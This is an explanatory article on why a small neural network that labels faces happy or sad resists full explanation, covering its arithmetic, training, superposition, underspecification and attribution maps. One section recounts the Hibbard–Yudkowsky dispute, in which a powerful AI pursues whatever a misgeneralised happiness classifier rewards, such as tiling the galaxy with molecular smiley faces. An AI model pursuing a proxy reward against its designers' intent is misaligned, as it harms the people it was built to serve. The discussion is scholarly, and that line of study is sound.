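# Why the designers of a neural network that labels faces happy or sad cannot fully explain its answers

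## A small network that labels faces happy or sad

Facial expression recognition is the use of computers to label the expression on a face in a photograph or video. Most programs that do this today are neural networks, which use long chains of simple arithmetic to turn the brightness values of an image into a label. Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues reviewed 167 studies in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) and found such networks used in pain assessment, driver monitoring, teaching software and advertising research. The task usually has seven or eight possible labels, but the simplest version has two, happy and sad.

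Building a two-label classifier is easy. In De Brabandere's school project *Happy or Sad?*, pupils draw twenty happy faces and twenty sad ones, upload pictures of the drawings to a web tool and press a button. In under a minute they have a working classifier, without writing any code. Explaining why it gives a particular answer is much harder, even for professionals who wrote every line of the program. They can print every number in the network and repeat all of its arithmetic, and still not know which property of the face produced the label. This difficulty is easiest to see in a network small enough to write out in full.

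### From pixels to two scores

Khorrami, Paine and Huang trained a fairly small network on greyscale photographs of faces and then examined how it worked internally in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?* (2015). The example network is the same as theirs except that it has two outputs, happy and sad, instead of six to eight.

A grey photograph of 96 by 96 pixels is a grid of 9,216 numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. The program first subtracts the mean brightness from every value and rescales the results to a standard spread, so a dim print and a bright print of the same face give similar numbers.

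The basic part of the network is the unit. A unit takes some numbers x, multiplies each by a weight w of its own, adds up the products, and gives zero if the sum is negative:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, including the constant b, called the bias. A layer is a set of units that all take the same input. Khorrami and colleagues left the bias out of the early layers because their network trained very quickly without it.

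A filter is a unit applied at every position of the image. In the first layer, each filter has 25 weights, arranged in a 5 by 5 square. The program lays the square over one corner of the photograph and computes a number, called an activation. It then moves the square by one pixel and repeats the process until it has 9,216 activations. A border of zeros around the photograph lets the square reach the edges. If a filter's upper rows of weights were positive and its lower rows negative, its activation would be high wherever a light strip lies above a dark one, for instance just above the line between closed lips. It would be just as high at the top edge of an eyebrow or a dark collar.

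The first layer has 64 filters and produces 64 grids of activations. Max pooling then divides each grid into 2 by 2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each block, which shrinks the grid to 48 by 48. Each of the 128 filters in the second layer takes all 64 grids as input, so it has 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 weights. A second round of pooling shrinks the grids to 24 by 24. The third layer has 256 filters with 3,200 weights each. A single activation in this layer depends on a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the original photograph. The patch is a third of the photograph's width, large enough to include a corner of the mouth and some of the cheek beside it.

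Quadrant pooling then divides each grid into four quarters and keeps one number from each, which in the example network is the largest. This leaves 1,024 numbers, which are the strongest activations of each of the 256 filters in the upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right of the picture. Each of 300 hidden units receives all 1,024 numbers. "Hidden" means only that the units' values are neither input nor output. The 300 results go to two output units, which skip the step that turns negative sums into zero.

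The two final numbers are the scores. Only their difference matters for the answer. Call it d, the happy score minus the sad score: the network answers happy when d is above zero and sad when it is below. To print a probability, the program converts d with the softmax formula, which for two labels comes to

p(happy) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A d of 0 gives 50% and a d of 3 gives about 95%. De Brabandere shows a drawing of a sad face that a classifier labelled happy, with 59% for happy and 41% for sad, which corresponds to a d of about 0.36. The percentage only restates d, so finding out whether the classifier is right 59% of the time on such drawings would take a separate test.

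### The code and the count

The whole program fits on less than a page. In pseudocode, with the training settings of Khorrami and colleagues:

```
network:
    input    96 x 96 grey pixels
    conv      64 filters 5 x 5, no bias;  relu;  max-pool 2 x 2
    conv     128 filters 5 x 5, no bias;  relu;  max-pool 2 x 2
    conv     256 filters 5 x 5, no bias;  relu;  quadrant-pool
    dense    300 units;  relu;  dropout 0.5
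    dense      2 units                      # happy score, sad score

set every weight to a small random number (biases to 0)
repeat until accuracy on held-out photographs stops rising:
    photos, labels = next 64 training examples
    shift, rotate, rescale or mirror each photo at random
    loss = average of -log(probability given to the correct label)
    for every weight w:
        slope = change in loss per unit change in w, plus 0.00001 * w
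        step[w] = 0.9 * step[w] - 0.01 * slope
        w = w + step[w]
```

"Conv" marks a layer of filters, "dense" marks a layer whose units take every number from the layer before, and "relu" marks the step that replaces negative sums with zero. Dropout sets half of the hidden units to zero at random during training, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. The loss grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and the last lines move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

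The designers chose everything in that listing: the number and size of the filters, the penalty, and the step size. They did not choose the weights, which make up nearly all of the finished classifier.

| Layer | Numbers produced for one photograph | Weights | Multiplications for one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 64 filters | 64 × 96 × 96 | 1,600 | 14,745,600 |
| Second, 128 filters | 128 × 48 × 48 | 204,800 | 471,859,200 |
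| Third, 256 filters | 256 × 24 × 24 | 819,200 | 471,859,200 |
| Hidden, 300 units | 300 | 307,500 | 307,200 |
| Output, 2 units | 2 | 602 | 600 |
| Total | about 1.03 million | 1,333,702 | 958,771,800 |

A designer could log all 958,771,800 multiplications for a single photograph, along with the additions and comparisons between them. The log would be a complete record of how the network produced that answer, and anyone who repeated the arithmetic would get the same two scores. Checking the multiplications by hand at one per second would take about thirty years. The log would also be hard to interpret, because no entry is labeled "mouth". An entry might give the largest activation of filter 117 in the lower left quarter, followed by the weight that multiplies it on the way to hidden unit 42.

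This network is also small. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, counted 11.7 million, 58.3 million and 82.9 million weights in three recent designs for expression recognition.

### Programs that did have a part for the mouth

A program that labels faces happy or sad can have named parts. Khorrami and colleagues describe an older family of programs with such parts, built on the Facial Action Coding System of the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. The system breaks facial expressions down into numbered movements called action units (AUs), each corresponding to a particular muscle group. AU12, the lip corner puller, makes a smile, and AU15, the lip corner depressor, draws the corners of the mouth down. Others cover the brows, eyelids, nose and chin. A human coder can record AU12 for a photograph without judging how the person feels.

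A program of this older kind ran a separate detector for each action unit and then looked up the combination, so that raised lip corners, for example, meant happy. When it called a face happy, its designers could point to the detector that had fired and the rule that had applied. But each detector needed careful engineering by hand to work well. In *OpenAHBU*, Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026), who built a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, write that deep networks beat the hand-crafted methods at almost every task but use cues that humans cannot interpret. They state this as background and did not measure it, and "cannot" may be too strong. Khorrami and colleagues found filters in their network whose activations rise with particular action units, including AU12. But they had to search for these filters after training, because no action unit appears in the code or in the training labels.

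### What the labels record

The network trains on pairs, each a photograph and a word. Where the word comes from decides what "happy" can mean in the output.

In some datasets, the label comes from an instruction. Someone asks a volunteer or an actor to look happy, takes the picture and labels it happy, so the label records the expression the person intended. The extended Cohn-Kanade set (CK+), one of the two that Khorrami and colleagues used, consists of short sequences. They took the neutral face at the start and the three most expressive frames at the end from each of 327 sequences. Other datasets come from the web. Their makers collect photographs with a search engine and pay people to judge them afterwards, so the label records an annotator's opinion, which may be wrong. Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025) compared 24 datasets in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets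 for Deep Learning* and made the same distinction.

Only four of the 24 sets aimed at spontaneous expressions, which their makers drew out by showing people videos. Networks did badly on these sets. Networks trained and tested on the posed RaFD set had an average F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.22 for the spontaneous ElderReact set. A perfect F1 score is 1, and a network can't get a high score just by favouring the most common label. Some of the gap may come from cutting videos into still frames, which posed photographs don't require. Even so, results on posed smiles may not hold for smiles in general.

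Annotators also disagree. AffectNet is the largest hand-labelled collection of faces from the web in common use. Two people independently labelled some of its images and agreed on only 60.7% of them, as Georgiou and colleagues note.

These labels do not record what anyone felt. Georgiou and colleagues distinguish the displayed expression from the person's inner state, and treat inferring the inner state as a different problem that usually needs more than a face. When the example network prints "happy", the answer means at most that the photograph looks more like the photographs that people labeled happy than the ones they labeled sad. Explaining the answer means explaining that resemblance, which does not show why the person in the picture was smiling or whether they were glad.

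### Smiling or not

Much of the research on explaining face classifiers uses the related task of labelling faces as smiling or not smiling, mostly because it is convenient. CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labels every picture with forty yes-or-no attributes, including "Smiling". Close to half of the photographs have that attribute, so the two classes are nearly equal in size. The faces are already aligned, and researchers have trained many image generators on the same pictures, which makes it easy to produce altered faces for experiments. Happy and sad are usually two of seven classes in a dataset, and in datasets collected from the web, happy faces tend to far outnumber sad ones.

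A smile classifier is an imperfect substitute for the example network. Its "smiling" label describes a movement, roughly AU12 (raised lip corners), and its other class contains all remaining faces, including neutral, bored, angry and frightened ones and a few sad ones. A mouth without AU12 need not show AU15 (lowered lip corners). Results on smile classifiers are therefore much more relevant to how the example network recognises happiness than to how it recognises sadness.

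Wang tested five released models on 2,052 posed photographs of 171 adults. The two trained on AffectNet labelled the neutral faces of people aged 69 and over as sad or angry 62% of the time. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because the study is a single-author preprint with 57 people in the oldest group. The error is easy to recognise, since a neutral face shows neither a smile nor sadness. Wang's models could answer "neutral", but the example network can only answer happy or sad, so it will give a neutral face one of those labels, sometimes with a high probability.

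### How accurate such networks are

Khorrami and colleagues' network reached 88.6% accuracy on the Toronto Face Dataset with seven labels and 95.1% on CK+ with eight. Without dropout or random alterations to the training photographs, the same network's accuracy was 79.0% and 78.2%.

The review by Georgiou and colleagues is the best guide to current networks. The highest accuracies it lists for still photographs from the web are 92.57% on RAF-DB, 91.62% on FER+, 74.09% on FER-2013 and 68.37% on AffectNet with seven labels. These figures come from the original papers, whose procedures differ, so small gaps are not meaningful. But the best score on FER+ is more than 17 points higher than the best on FER-2013, although FER+ contains the same photographs with new labels from a crowd of annotators. Different networks achieved the two scores, but much of the lower accuracy on FER-2013 is probably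 due to its labels. The same seems true of AffectNet, where networks agree with the labels about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

Networks also score lower on photographs from a collection they weren't trained on. One network in the review scored 92.21% on RAF-DB after training on RAF-DB, but 76.16% after training on AffectNet. On AffectNet, it scored 66.42% after training on AffectNet and 47.57% after training on RAF-DB. So some of what a network learns is specific to the labelling habits, picture quality or mix of faces in its training collection.

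These figures are averages over all the labels, and happy is the easiest to recognize. Wang's five models each found at least 99% of the happy faces in her posed photographs. *ExpressNet-MoE* (2025) reports its highest accuracy for happy on every dataset it covers. *FIELDS* (2025), which reads expressions from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the face, rarely confuses happy with the negative expressions, and most of its errors are between similar pairs such as fear and surprise.

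Sad faces are harder to label than happy ones. *Facial Expression Recognition Using Residual Masking Network* (Pham, Vu and Tran, 2026) gives scores of 0.91 for happy and 0.59 for sad on FER-2013. The paper appeared online as a preprint in 2026, but the model's download page, Hugging Face's *Residual Masking Network (RMN)*, lists it under a 2020 conference and offers a model file dated November 2019. The scores are therefore several years old, but perhaps not very outdated, because the network's overall accuracy of 74.14% is level with the best FER-2013 figure in the 2026 review. Pham and colleagues put human accuracy on the same photographs at about 65%.

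A network that only has to tell happy from sad avoids most of the confusions that lower these averages, such as mistaking anger for disgust, so it should score well above the seven-way figures. That makes it a fair test case for explanation, because poor accuracy is not the reason its designers cannot fully explain its answers.

### Four things a designer might explain

Someone who asks why the network called a photograph happy may want any of four different things.

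They may want to know which pixels of this photograph pushed d up or down. The answer is a region, such as the lower third of the picture. It doesn't show whether the shape of the lips mattered, or the teeth, or a shadow under the nose.

The designers may want to know what the network detects. Knowing which region of the face it relies on would not tell them whether it detects visible teeth or raised lip corners, because both are in the same region and a broad grin has both. To answer the question, they have to name a property and connect it to particular activations.

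They may be asking how the network combines the properties it detects. Visible teeth might raise d by the same amount in every photograph, or only when the brows are not drawn together, since people also bare their teeth in anger. A list of detected properties does not show which is true, because the weights between layers determine how the properties combine.

Or they may be asking why training produced this function rather than another that fits the training photographs equally well. The causes are the training data, the random starting weights and the update rule, so examining the photograph being labeled doesn't answer the question.

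An explanation of any of these kinds is faithful if it describes what the network computes, whether or not it makes sense to a person. The log of 958,771,800 multiplications is faithful by that definition, but it is too long to be useful to anyone. An explanation such as "the corners of the mouth turn up" is short and easy to follow, but it may be false.

Even when a face is smiling, the smile may not be why the classifier labels it happy. De Brabandere warns her pupils that a classifier might label drawings happy whenever they are close to the camera lens, or sad whenever the pencil is dark. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training pictures but has nothing to do with the expression. In Wang's example for photographs, the lighting common to happy training pictures is a shortcut, while raised mouth corners are a genuine cue for happiness. Suppose a pupil's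 classifier relies on closeness, and the pupil explains one of its answers by pointing to the smile in the drawing. The explanation sounds convincing because the smile is there and the label is correct. To find out whether it is faithful, the pupil has to change one thing at a time. If the smile was responsible, redrawing the mouth as a flat line at the same distance from the lens should lower d, and moving the original drawing further away should leave d roughly unchanged.

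## How training produces a function that nobody wrote

A pupil's classifier can come to rely on how close the face is to the lens because a training step uses little more than the error on each photograph and the activations that the photograph produced. The calculation is the same whether a unit was active because of a smile or because the face filled the frame.

### One training step

Take a photograph with the label happy, to which the example network gives a 0.7 probability of happy. The corresponding d is about 0.85, and the loss is −log(0.7), or 0.36. To find out how to change the weights, the program first works out how the loss changes with d. With softmax and this loss, that slope is the probability of happy minus a target, which is 1 for a happy face and 0 for a sad one:

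error on d = 0.7 − 1 = −0.3

The minus sign means that a higher d would lower the loss.

Now take a single weight, the one that connects a certain hidden unit to the happy score. The unit's activation for this photograph is 2, so any small increase in the weight raises d by twice as much. The slope of the loss for this weight is therefore −0.3 × 2 = −0.6. The program moves the weight against the slope, scaled by the learning rate of 0.01:

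change in w = −0.01 × (−0.6) = +0.006

The weight from the same unit to the sad score falls by 0.006. Together the two changes raise d by 0.024, which raises the probability of happy from 0.700 to 0.705. The full program works on the same principle, with the refinements shown in the listing, such as averaging over 64 photographs.

A procedure called backpropagation calculates the slopes for weights in earlier layers by working back through the layers above them. Suppose the hidden unit's weights are 0.05 to the happy score and −0.03 to the sad score, so that raising its activation by 1 adds 0.08 to d. A weight that brings an activation of 1.5 into the hidden unit then has a slope of −0.3 × 0.08 × 1.5 = −0.036, and it rises by 0.00036. If the hidden unit had been at zero, the weight would not have changed. The program repeats this multiplication down to the 1,600 weights of the first layer.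 For a filter, it adds up the slopes from all the positions that affected the scores.

The next photograph may change the weight in the opposite direction. Suppose a sad face gives the same hidden unit an activation of 2, and the network assigns the face a 0.4 probability of being happy. The error on d is then +0.4, and the output weight falls by 0.008. A weight's final value is its random starting value plus all of these adjustments. With 10,000 photographs and a hundred passes through them, the program makes about 21 billion adjustments to the example network's weights.

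The designers chose the learning rate, the collection of photographs, and the loss that turns a probability of 0.7 into an error of −0.3. But the activation of 2 came from the photograph and the weights at that moment. Whether the weight ends up positive or negative depends on which faces activate the unit and how those faces are labeled. If most of the happy photographs had bright backgrounds, the weight on a unit that responds to bright backgrounds would be pushed mostly upward, even with the same code.

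### A short program and a long list of weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that people understand the program that defines a network but not the trained network it produces. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn what those lines do. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know feels they grasp how it processes an image.

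Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by compression, arguing that a description has to be compact before anyone can meaningfully understand it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for Go. Any handful of Go rules leaves out many others that would still improve play, and instruction books have mostly failed to reduce the game to a few principles. Object recognition resembles Go, they argue, because most of the information in a trained network comes from the world, which is full of facts that follow from no general rule, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They also cite work on shrinking networks trained on ImageNet, a large benchmark of object photographs. Engineers could not readily get these networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even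 the shrunken networks were unreadable.

Telling happy faces from sad ones should compress far better than sorting objects into a thousand classes. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people can build good models of simple domains, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns. A happy-or-sad label carries at most one bit of information, while a label chosen from a thousand object classes can carry about ten. The labels on 10,000 faces therefore hold at most 10,000 bits, or about 1.25 kilobytes. The example network's weights take up 5.3 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format, so the labels can account for almost none of that. People also already have a short rule for this task, like those for tic-tac-toe: raised lip corners mean happy and lowered ones mean sad.

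However, the network's input is pixels, not the lip corners that the rule uses. The builders of action-unit detectors put a lot of work into finding lip corners under different lighting, at different head angles and behind beards. Lillicrap and Kording note that even networks for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits with only ten labels, do not readily compress into a form that people can read.

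A larger problem is that a short rule for a task may not describe how a particular network performs it. A network that never lost at tic-tac-toe might have learned to play without using the three rules. Anyone who claims that the lip-corner rule explains the face classifier has to run both on the same photographs and check that they agree, including on the faces that the network gets wrong. Having only two labels makes it much more likely that a compact solution exists, but doesn't guarantee that training found it.

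Ierusalem and Senin (2019), replying to Lillicrap and Kording in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, say that understanding a network's code doesn't mean understanding the network, just as understanding physics doesn't mean understanding the brain. They think code is clear because programmers know it at every level, from the single instruction to the whole program, and can trace what a mistake at one level does at the next. Compactness is not the reason, they argue, because people would understand the code better even if a model had 10,000 lines of it and only 1,000 weights. They require an explanation of a network to cover every level of description, leave no surprises between levels and hold up against new facts. Someone who understood networks, they suggest, could say that 101 layers would work better than 100.

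Their paper contains no experiments, and few large programs of any sort would meet their standard. Still, the point about prediction applies to the training code itself. Designers understand the code's instructions but can only partly predict what it will produce. Khorrami and colleagues knew exactly what dropout and random alterations do to the numbers, but they had to run the program to learn how much the two together would raise the network's accuracy.

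Yarkoni had objected to such claims of ignorance three years before Lillicrap and Kording's paper, in a workshop talk titled *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?* He found the "mysterian" view surprising, because the people who express it often understand an enormous amount about their systems, and troubling, because it leaves little hope of ever learning what networks learn. Yet his practical advice is close to Lillicrap and Kording's. He recommends studying architectures and algorithms and largely sidestepping the question of what information a network contains. That may be good advice for researchers who want to build better networks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a network labeled a particular photograph happy.

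### Why the weights are hard to read

A smaller list of weights would still be hard to read, partly because a unit's place in the list means nothing. If a designer swaps hidden units 42 and 117, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, every photograph still gets the same two scores. The 300 hidden units can be arranged in 300! orders, a number with 615 digits, and every order produces the same function.

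A designer cannot call a weight important just because it is large. Doubling a hidden unit's bias and all its incoming weights doubles its activation, but halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Reordering the hidden units matters less, since a unit computes the same thing in any position, but it means that unit 42 in one trained copy has no particular relation to unit 42 in another.

A more serious difficulty is that a unit's effect depends on the other units. Suppose one hidden unit adds 1 to d whenever the mouth is open. A designer who examined only that unit would conclude that the network treats open mouths as a sign of happiness. But a second unit might subtract 1.6 only when the mouth is open and the brows are drawn together. For a crying face with both features, the two units together lower d by 0.6. With 300 hidden units, there are 44,850 pairs to check for interactions,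 and larger groups can interact too.

A single unit may also take part in storing several unrelated properties. Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated with very small networks that a network can store more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of spectacles, and the name for this kind of storage is superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the toy model in two lines:

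x = Wf

f′ = max(0, Wᵀx + b)

Here f lists the strength of each feature, and x is the shorter list of unit values used to store them. The weights W convert f into x, and the same weights, transposed, are then used to compute f′, the network's reconstruction of f.

In a simple example, two units represent three features: spectacles, a beard and a hand near the face. Two numbers define an arrow on a flat sheet of paper, so W can give each feature its own arrow of length 1. The best arrangement spaces the arrows as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees: (1, 0) for spectacles, (−0.5, 0.87) for a beard and (−0.5, −0.87) for a hand. In this example, b is zero.

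If the photograph contains only spectacles, the two units hold (1, 0). To read a feature back, the network multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the products. This gives 1 for spectacles and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The last step turns negative numbers into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. The −0.5 values are interference, which arises because three features share two units. It does no harm as long as only one feature occurs at a time.

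| In the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Spectacles, read back | Beard, read back | Hand, read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beard | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hand | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spectacles and beard | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When glasses and a beard occur together, they interfere with each other, and the network recovers each at half strength. When all three features are present, their arrows cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

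This arrangement still works well if the features are rare. If each appears in 5% of photographs, independently of the others, the average squared error per photograph is about 0.004. If the network instead used one unit for spectacles, one for beards and none for hands, the error would be about 0.05, more than ten times as large. The first arrangement would work poorly for visible teeth and raised lip corners, because they occur together in every broad grin.

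A designer who looks at unit 1 alone sees −0.5 for both a beard and a hand. To tell them apart, the designer has to look at both units and know the directions of the arrows, which appear nowhere in the code. A real network may have hundreds of units and an unknown number of features. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover such directions.

Unlike the hidden units in the example network, the toy model's two units can go below zero, so the same three arrows would not fit in the example network unchanged. Elhage and colleagues found that a small network can also compute with features while they are in superposition. Their results make it plausible that face classifiers store features this way, but finding out whether a particular classifier does requires measurement.

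### Equal accuracy, different functions

Even a designer who could read every weight would be reading the result of a single training run. A second run with new random starting weights produces different final weights and often a different function.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training program underspecified when it can return many different functions that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from the familiar problem in which the data favour a shortcut, so every run should learn it. When a program is underspecified, two runs with the same code and data can produce one network that relies on the shortcut and another that does not.

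*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a clear example from outside image labelling. Networks learned to classify strings of parentheses from training data that fitted two different rules. Under the nesting rule, a string is correct if every bracket closes properly. Under the counting rule, it only needs equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so ")(" passes only the counting rule. Judged by the nesting rule on new strings chosen to tell the two apart, a network that had learned nesting scored 100% and a network that had learned counting scored 0%.

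Visible teeth and raised lip corners could be a similar pair in a collection of broad grins. The image measurements cited here come from networks that label objects, not expressions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in a run. The copies were all right about 75.9% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Yet on average, two copies gave different labels to 16.0% of the test images, and to 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings.

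Some of this disagreement is a by-product of low accuracy. The copies were right on only 25.9% of the ObjectNet images, and with many labels available, copies that are wrong can easily give different answers. The results on deliberately damaged images are harder to dismiss. When the researchers pixelated the test images, the standard deviation in accuracy between copies grew from 0.1 to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged ones. Ten networks for diagnosing eye disease showed a similar pattern. They differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training, and their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training.

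There is less room for disagreement with only two labels. Two happy-or-sad classifiers that are each right on 95% of the test photographs can disagree on at most 10% of them. But their test accuracy doesn't limit how often they might disagree on faces from another collection.

In the preprint *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of randomness by training pools of 100 networks in which only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, or only the dropout varied. The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many models that fit equally well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels, average accuracy was about 86% in every pool. Among networks of nearly equal accuracy, up to about half of the test images got conflicting labels from at least two networks. On Fashion-MNIST,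 an easier set of clothing pictures, the share was typically below 20%. These percentages look worse than D'Amour and colleagues' 16.0% partly because an image counts as a conflict even if only one network in a large pool labels it differently.

Apicella and colleagues also compared networks that gave an image the same label. Their attribution maps, pictures that estimate how much each pixel contributed to the answer, did not always highlight the same pixels. The researchers caution that differing maps do not prove that the networks work differently inside. Even so, a designer cannot assume that an explanation of one network's answer also holds for another network that gives the same answer.

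Evidence suggests that these differences do not make some runs better than others overall. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used 60,000 networks for each of several training lengths to test whether seeds that did well on some images also did well on others. Test accuracy could differ by more than one point between seeds, but the study attributes almost all of this to the limited size of the test set. A seed that did well on one half of the test images had no real advantage on the other half. This fits well with underspecification, since the networks are about equally good on familiar data but make their mistakes on different images.

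The seed can have a more lasting effect on other properties. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that no tiny change to the pixels would alter a network's answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. For networks trained on images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

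Seeds matter in classifying facial expressions too. *Evaluation of Self-taught Learning-based Representations for Facial Emotion Recognition* (2022) trained ten encoder networks that differed only in their seed and used their outputs to classify JAFFE, a set of expression photographs. With one type of classifier, accuracy ranged from 28.03% to 52.90%. Because accuracy varied so much, the runs show that training was unstable, but not whether equally accurate networks would disagree. To test the example network for underspecification, its designers would have to train it many times, keep the copies with equal accuracy and compare their answers on new faces.

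### The dispute over smiley faces

An early argument about AI safety concerned what a machine learns from pictures of happy people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted to ensure that machines far more intelligent than humans would be safe. He did not trust fixed laws, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He proposed instead that engineers build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Human happiness would then reinforce whatever behaviour led to it. He recognised the danger that a machine maximising average happiness might be rewarded when unhappy people died.

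Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised the plan in a book chapter that he circulated as a draft in 2006. If a superintelligence had such a recogniser as its values, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" He compared the plan with a story about an army network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks and had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. (He later wrote that he had never found an original source for the story and that it might not be true.)

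Hibbard (2006) raised three objections in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists. He wrote that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He also wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, and tiny molecular smiley faces would not fool them. Finally, he said he had replaced the plan in 2004 with one in which the recogniser keeps learning, guided by the agreement of the people it recognises.

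Yudkowsky (2006) replied a day later that the problem was general to supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and that Hibbard had not shown any algorithm that avoided it. He argued that the machine cannot make molecular smiley faces at first, so nobody gives it an example labelled "not a smile", and that once it can make them, the correction comes too late. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version.

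Yudkowsky gave the argument its fullest form in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 blog post. He lists training examples for a machine, with three smiles marked positive and frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative. The machine must then classify new objects, including molecular smiley faces. It could group the smiley faces with the smiles or with everything else. Both groupings fit every training label, so which one the machine adopts depends on how it generalises.

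Later evidence supports Yudkowsky on that narrow point. The parenthesis networks learned two different rules that fitted the same examples. The example network's training leaves the same gap, because all its pictures are faces. It will still print happy or sad when given a smiley badge, a cat or a blank wall.

Hibbard's second objection amounts to a forecast that better recognisers will make the same distinctions as people. Some results suggest they will. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network that was first trained on a much bigger image collection, and its copies disagreed on 25.3% of the ObjectNet images, about half as many as the copies of ResNet-50. But copies can agree and still be wrong, and these were right on only 52.0% of the images. The catastrophe that Yudkowsky describes would also require an enormously powerful machine that pursues whatever the classifier rewards.

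Whether a smiley face should count as happy depends on what the classifier is for. De Brabandere's pupils train theirs on pencil drawings, so a circle with two dots and an upturned curve is a correct example of a happy face. Labeling the same drawing happy would be a mistake for Hibbard's purpose.

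## Maps of where in the face the answer comes from

To find out which parts of a photograph pushed the score difference d up or down, designers can use an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a share of d and shows it as a colour over the face. For the example network, the map has to divide d among 9,216 pixels, and there are infinitely many ways to do that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that the optimal division may be impossible to determine without outside constraints. Each attribution method therefore relies on its own assumption about what a fair division is.

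### The plain gradient

If backpropagation starts from d instead of the loss and continues down to the input, it gives the slope of d for each pixel:

gᵢ = ∂d / ∂xᵢ

If gᵢ is 0.02, raising the brightness of pixel i by a small amount h raises d by about 0.02h. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all 9,216 slopes.

Programs draw the slopes in two ways. A signed map might use red for pixels where more brightness raises d and blue for pixels where it lowers d. An absolute map shows only the size of the slope, so a bright patch on it could have counted for happy or for sad. The colors on a signed map show how changing a pixel's brightness would affect d, not whether that part of the face looks happy. For example, the shadow at a lip corner may be blue because darkening it further would raise d.

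The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be zero for a cue that mattered a lot. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1 but stops rising at x = 1. The slope at x = 2 is therefore zero, although x caused the whole change. If a broad smile brings the network to a flat region like this, the gradient map is blank over the mouth.

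### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with plateaus by measuring the slope along the whole way up. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of any cue. The program blends the baseline into the photograph in, say, 50 small steps, computes the gradient at each step and averages the results:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope of d for pixel i on the way from x′ to x)

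These values always add up to d for the photograph minus d for the baseline, a property called completeness. If d is 3 for the photograph and 0 for the baseline, and the values for the mouth's pixels add up to 2, the method attributes two thirds of the answer to the mouth. Maps usually show pixels with positive values in red and those with negative values in blue.

The choice of baseline affects the map. The first factor in the formula is zero for any pixel that equals its baseline value, so that pixel gets no credit, however much the network depends on it. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline for networks that label objects, but this would give no credit to a fully black gap between open lips. The example network subtracts the mean brightness from every photograph, so its natural baseline of all zeros is a uniform grey. Pixels of average brightness, which may include much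 of the skin, would then get no credit.

Integrated gradients follows a straight path from baseline to photograph. In its favour, Sundararajan and colleagues prove that no other single-path method always gives equal credit to inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

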